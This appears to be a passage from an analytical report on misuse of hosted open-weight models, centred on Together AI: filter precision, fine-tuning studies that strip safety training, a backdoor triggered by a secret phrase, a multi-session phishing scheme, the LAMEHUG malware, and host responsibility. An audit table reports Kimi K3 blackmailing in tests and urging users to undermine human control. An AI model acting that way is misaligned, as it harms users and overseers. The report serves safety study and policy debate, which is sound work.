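| Harmful | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmless | 39,800 | 955,200 | 995,000 |
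| Total | 43,800 | 956,200 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 4,000 divided by 43,800, or about 9%. Ten out of eleven flags are wrong, although the filter judges 96% of harmless requests correctly, because there are 199 harmless requests for every harmful one. In general, if p is the harmful share, R is recall and F is the false positive rate, then

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F).

If 5% of requests were harmful, the same filter's precision would be 51%. Precision and F1 scores from a benchmark where half the examples are harmful therefore don't hold for an application where few requests are harmful.

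If the application automatically blocks every flagged request, it stops 4,000 harmful requests and refuses 39,800 legitimate ones. That may be acceptable for a children's homework helper, where a refusal does little harm, but it would be hard to defend for a service that answers medical questions.

Sending flagged items to human reviewers instead of refusing them automatically avoids most wrongful refusals, but at one minute each, 43,800 items would take 730 hours. The filter still saves a lot of work, since about one in eleven flagged items is harmful, compared with one in 200 overall. Review usually happens after the user has received the answer, so it's better suited to suspending repeat offenders than to preventing a single harmful reply. It also requires stored text, which the customer would have to keep under Together AI's zero data retention setting.

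A developer can combine the two by blocking only the highest-scoring text and reviewing text in the middle range. Triton AI's *Safety and security* recommends human review for high-impact actions and a plan for when the classifier returns an invalid verdict.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but recall can fall steeply. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that a safety classifier held to a 1% false positive rate caught 40.0% of harmful items when it answered directly and only 13.8% when it reasoned first. In the example above, the classifier answering directly would catch 2,000 harmful requests and raise 9,950 false alarms. Reasoning improved overall accuracy in that study, so a developer who chose a classifier by accuracy alone could pick the worse one for automatic blocking.

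A developer can't learn from benchmarks which of these situations applies to their own users. Checking live traffic is laborious, because the harmful messages the filter missed are mixed in with the harmless ones it passed. In the example, a reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged requests would find about one that was harmful.

Tests of single conversations do not measure harm that someone spreads over many requests. A fraudster could ask for a polite notice about account maintenance, then open a new session for a list of phrases that banks use, and another for a translation. Llama Guard 4's template instructs the model to classify only the last message in one conversation. Each of these requests is harmless by itself, so a classifier with a perfect benchmark score would correctly label all three "safe".

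## Misuse of hosted and fine-tuned open models, and how hosts answer

When a host runs no text filter, the main technical barrier to misuse is the chat model's own safety training. Customers who fine-tune a model can remove that training cheaply, sometimes without meaning to, and some of the models Together AI serves help with hacking even without fine-tuning. There is little public evidence of criminals using hosted open models, and hosts and their critics disagree about who should prevent such misuse.

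### What fine-tuning does to safety training

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B chat model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that got the worst rating. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers.

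| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | After | Llama 2 7B, before | After |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The last two rows matter more for an honest business. A company that fine-tunes a model to help with homework could weaken its safety training without noticing, because the company probably wouldn't test it with requests for malware.

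These models are now old, but *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) found the same effect. Training on data with no harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 11.7% to 21.3% for Mistral 7B and from 2.4% to 4.7% for Qwen 7B. The size of the effect depends on the model.

OpenAI studied a much better-funded attacker before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of GPU time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They gave the model an extra round of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for chosen behaviour. This cut its refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly 0% and left its general ability intact.

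They then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Its biology scores rose, partly because it no longer refused, but it beat OpenAI's closed model o3 on only one of the company's own tests, by one point. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. The hacking training made little difference. The model mostly failed because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly and giving up too early.

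Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model added little risk. That conclusion served OpenAI's interests and depended on what the model could do in 2025. The result on refusals will probably hold up better, since the method doesn't require a weak model.

Developers may be able to build safeguards that are harder to remove. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer can consistently undo existing safeguards. They instead filtered text related to dangerous biology out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The resulting models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter removed, and were no worse at unrelated subjects.

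The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, and no defence in the study stopped attackers who combined such prompts with fine-tuning. Partial filtering may also achieve little. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues saw no substantial effect on its biology scores.

A host can't do any of this, because it receives the model after the developer has trained it. Filtering would also do little against phishing, which requires only ordinary writing skill.

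### What customers can train at Together AI

On 13 October 2026 Together AI added a service called post-training, a more flexible alternative to its managed fine-tuning. Customers write the training program themselves. Their code assembles each batch of examples and chooses the loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise. Together AI runs the computation on its GPUs and charges by the minute.

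Customers can use the service to apply reinforcement learning, the method OpenAI used on gpt-oss, to some of the largest open-weight models, including Kimi K3, Meta's Muse Spark Open and, since 4 November, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Wallace and colleagues assumed that their attacker had strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning. Customers can now rent that infrastructure, though they still need the expertise and the data. At least one other company sells a similar product, Tinker, and scripts written for it run on Together AI's service with few changes.

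Together AI's announcement of post-training does not mention screening training data or testing the resulting models for safety. The fine-tuning guides listed in its documentation index cover subjects such as file formats, job monitoring and deployment, but none is about harmful content. The company may run checks that it does not document.

If it wanted to add checks, it could screen the data, add safety examples or test the finished model. Experiments have found weaknesses in all of these:

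- **Screening the data.** Qi and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 17 of 100 harmful instructions, while GPT-4 flagged all 100 examples. But neither flagged a set of ten examples that contained nothing openly harmful and still removed most of the models' safety training. In *Alleviating the Fear*, the best moderator, GPT-4o, missed 392 of 1,500 harmful questions. Training on those 392 raised three models' rates of harmful answers to between 20% and 50%.
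- **Adding safety examples.** When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 examples of proper refusals with 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. That is still more than ten times the original rate.
- **Testing the finished model.** Qi and colleagues also trained a model that gave harmful answers to only 4.2% of test prompts, but to 63.3% when the prompt contained a secret phrase. A routine safety test would miss this.

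These checks would still catch careless customers and unsophisticated attackers. They suit managed fine-tuning better than post-training, where the customer's program can supply examples batch by batch, so there may be no complete file to inspect. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates its own practice answers, and the only sign of harmful intent may be the customer's rule for scoring them.

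*Surgery* (2026) argues that a company that fine-tunes a model and then serves it is fully responsible for the model's safety. That seems too strong for Together AI, because customers can download a fine-tuned model and run it elsewhere. But Together AI controls the training, and it also controls access to the model if the customer serves it on a Together AI dedicated endpoint.

### Misuse without fine-tuning

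Attackers may not need fine-tuning to misuse two of the models Together AI serves, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that it refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government institutes that test AI models, reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks either. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

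People also share open models that they have altered to stop refusing requests. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* found almost no guardrails on these. Since Together AI accepts uploaded models, a customer could presumably run one there.

A host's filter can change what users get from the same model. In August 2026, Agarwal compared Kimi K3 served by its developer, Moonshot, which filters requests, with the same model on Together AI, where he recorded no filter (*Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, 2026).

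| Kimi K3's behaviour | Moonshot | Together AI |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Resorted to blackmail in a test scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Tried to persuade users to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |
| Declined unsafe prompts | 98% | 86.5% |
| Declined harmless prompts | 70% | 4% |

One person ran this audit. The model reasoned before answering on Moonshot but not on Together AI, so the filter can't explain all of the differences in the first two rows. The last row is clearer, because Moonshot returned empty answers to most of the harmless prompts. Moonshot gave users a little more protection from unsafe prompts than Together AI did.

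### Recorded misuse

The best-documented attack using a hosted open model went through Hugging Face. In July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, reported that attackers had emailed malware called LAMEHUG to Ukrainian officials. The malware sent written instructions through Hugging Face's hosted service to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It then ran the commands the model wrote, which gathered details of the infected computer and copied documents. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group tied to Russian military intelligence.

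LAMEHUG asked for commands that list a computer's settings or copy files, as system administrators also do, so a text filter would probably not have stopped it. A host might have had a better chance of detecting it by looking for similar requests from many unrelated computers.

No public report appears to name Together AI as the host in a case like this, but that is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Investigators could identify the host in the LAMEHUG case because they had the malware, which contained the details of the service it called. A fraudster who asks a model for a phishing email and pastes it into a message leaves no such trace. Together AI doesn't keep the text of requests under its default setting, and its terms don't require it to publish the cases it finds.

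Closed providers detect some misuse by monitoring for it. During Agarwal's audit, OpenAI revoked his access key for prohibited biological use after he sent it biology test questions. He was doing safety research, so the case also shows that enforcement can affect legitimate users. Agarwal does not mention any similar action by Together AI.

### How far hosted models lag behind closed ones

How much a host's safeguards matter depends on what its models can do. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) estimates that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used different tests and slightly older models, and estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to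 prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards.

The gap is smaller across general benchmarks. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026. Together AI had been serving it since 5 November, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

These abilities are already useful for real attacks. Mozilla's fixes for security flaws in its Firefox browser can become public before users receive the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3, which Together AI also serves, to turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

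### Should hosts be responsible?

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies that rent out computing power could help governments regulate AI, because they can verify customers, keep records and cut off access. The paper is mainly concerned with training very large models, but the argument extends to hosts. A developer can never recall a model's weights once it has published them, but a host knows which account is using a model, takes payment for it and can stop serving it at any time. A host could also monitor and filter an open model much as the developer of a closed model does, so on this view, leaving it unfiltered is the host's choice.

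Together AI doesn't appear to have answered this criticism directly, beyond saying it doesn't "layer censorship on top" of the models it hosts. Advocates of open models have made several replies on behalf of hosts in general.

How easily someone can run an open model elsewhere depends on its size. The model used in the LAMEHUG attack fits on a single data-centre GPU, so losing access to Hugging Face would have been a minor obstacle for a state-backed group. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, so holding them in memory would take about eighteen 80-gigabyte GPUs. To run it elsewhere, most people would have to use another host or rent a cluster of GPUs.

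If only one host were strict, attackers would therefore mostly move to its competitors. A rule that all large hosts followed could keep the biggest models from people without money or skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards themselves, and treats highly motivated attackers as the greater concern. A common rule would do less to stop those attackers, and it would help only for a limited time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer GPU match the best AI models within a year.

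*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that critics should assess open models by their marginal risk, which is the harm they add beyond what people could already do with closed models and existing tools such as web search. It also argues that most studies of misuse had not made this comparison. Percy Liang, a co-founder of Together AI, co-wrote the paper.

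The comparison is useful, but it can make every host look harmless. If five hosts serve the same model, each can correctly say that an attacker would lose almost nothing if that host stopped serving it, even though all five together make the model far easier to use. Wallace and colleagues raise a similar problem with model releases, where each one could add little risk but the series could still reach a dangerous level. They recommend considering absolute risk as well.

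Predictions of harm are also hard to test. In the autumn, the open-model advocate Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 was as capable as Claude Mythos, a closed model whose hacking abilities had caused alarm in April, and that little had changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. After a wave of serious software vulnerabilities in October, he largely stood by this in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) but was "nervous about it". He pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. A month is a short time to detect harm, since victims often discover intrusions late.

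A children's homework helper and a company that tests its clients' security need to block different things, and Moonshot's refusals of harmless prompts show the harm a bad universal filter can do. These are reasons not to apply one broad filter to everyone, but a host could still block a few extreme categories for all customers and let each customer decide what else to block.

**Customers need privacy.** AISI counts private hosting among the benefits of open models, since no data has to go back to the developer. Qi and colleagues note that inspecting customers' training data raises privacy and intellectual property concerns. These are good reasons not to store prompts or let staff read them, but weaker reasons to reject an automatic check that keeps no text.

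### What other hosts do

Other hosts also let customers turn off image filters. Replicate's *Safety checking*, as it stood in January 2025, described a filter that was on when people generated images with certain models on its website. API customers could turn it off. The company explained that the filter sometimes blocked safe images and that customers might prefer to use their own filter.

The host each::labs also has a filter that is on by default, though customers can turn it off for some models. *Safety Checker*, a page each::labs updated in November 2026, says the company's child-safety rules always apply, even when the filter is off. Child sexual abuse material remains prohibited, and each::labs may refuse or report a request whatever its settings. The page doesn't explain how the company detects such requests, so outsiders can't tell how well the rules work. Together AI's terms prohibit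 material harmful to minors, but its guide to the image filter describes no check that stays on when a customer disables the filter.
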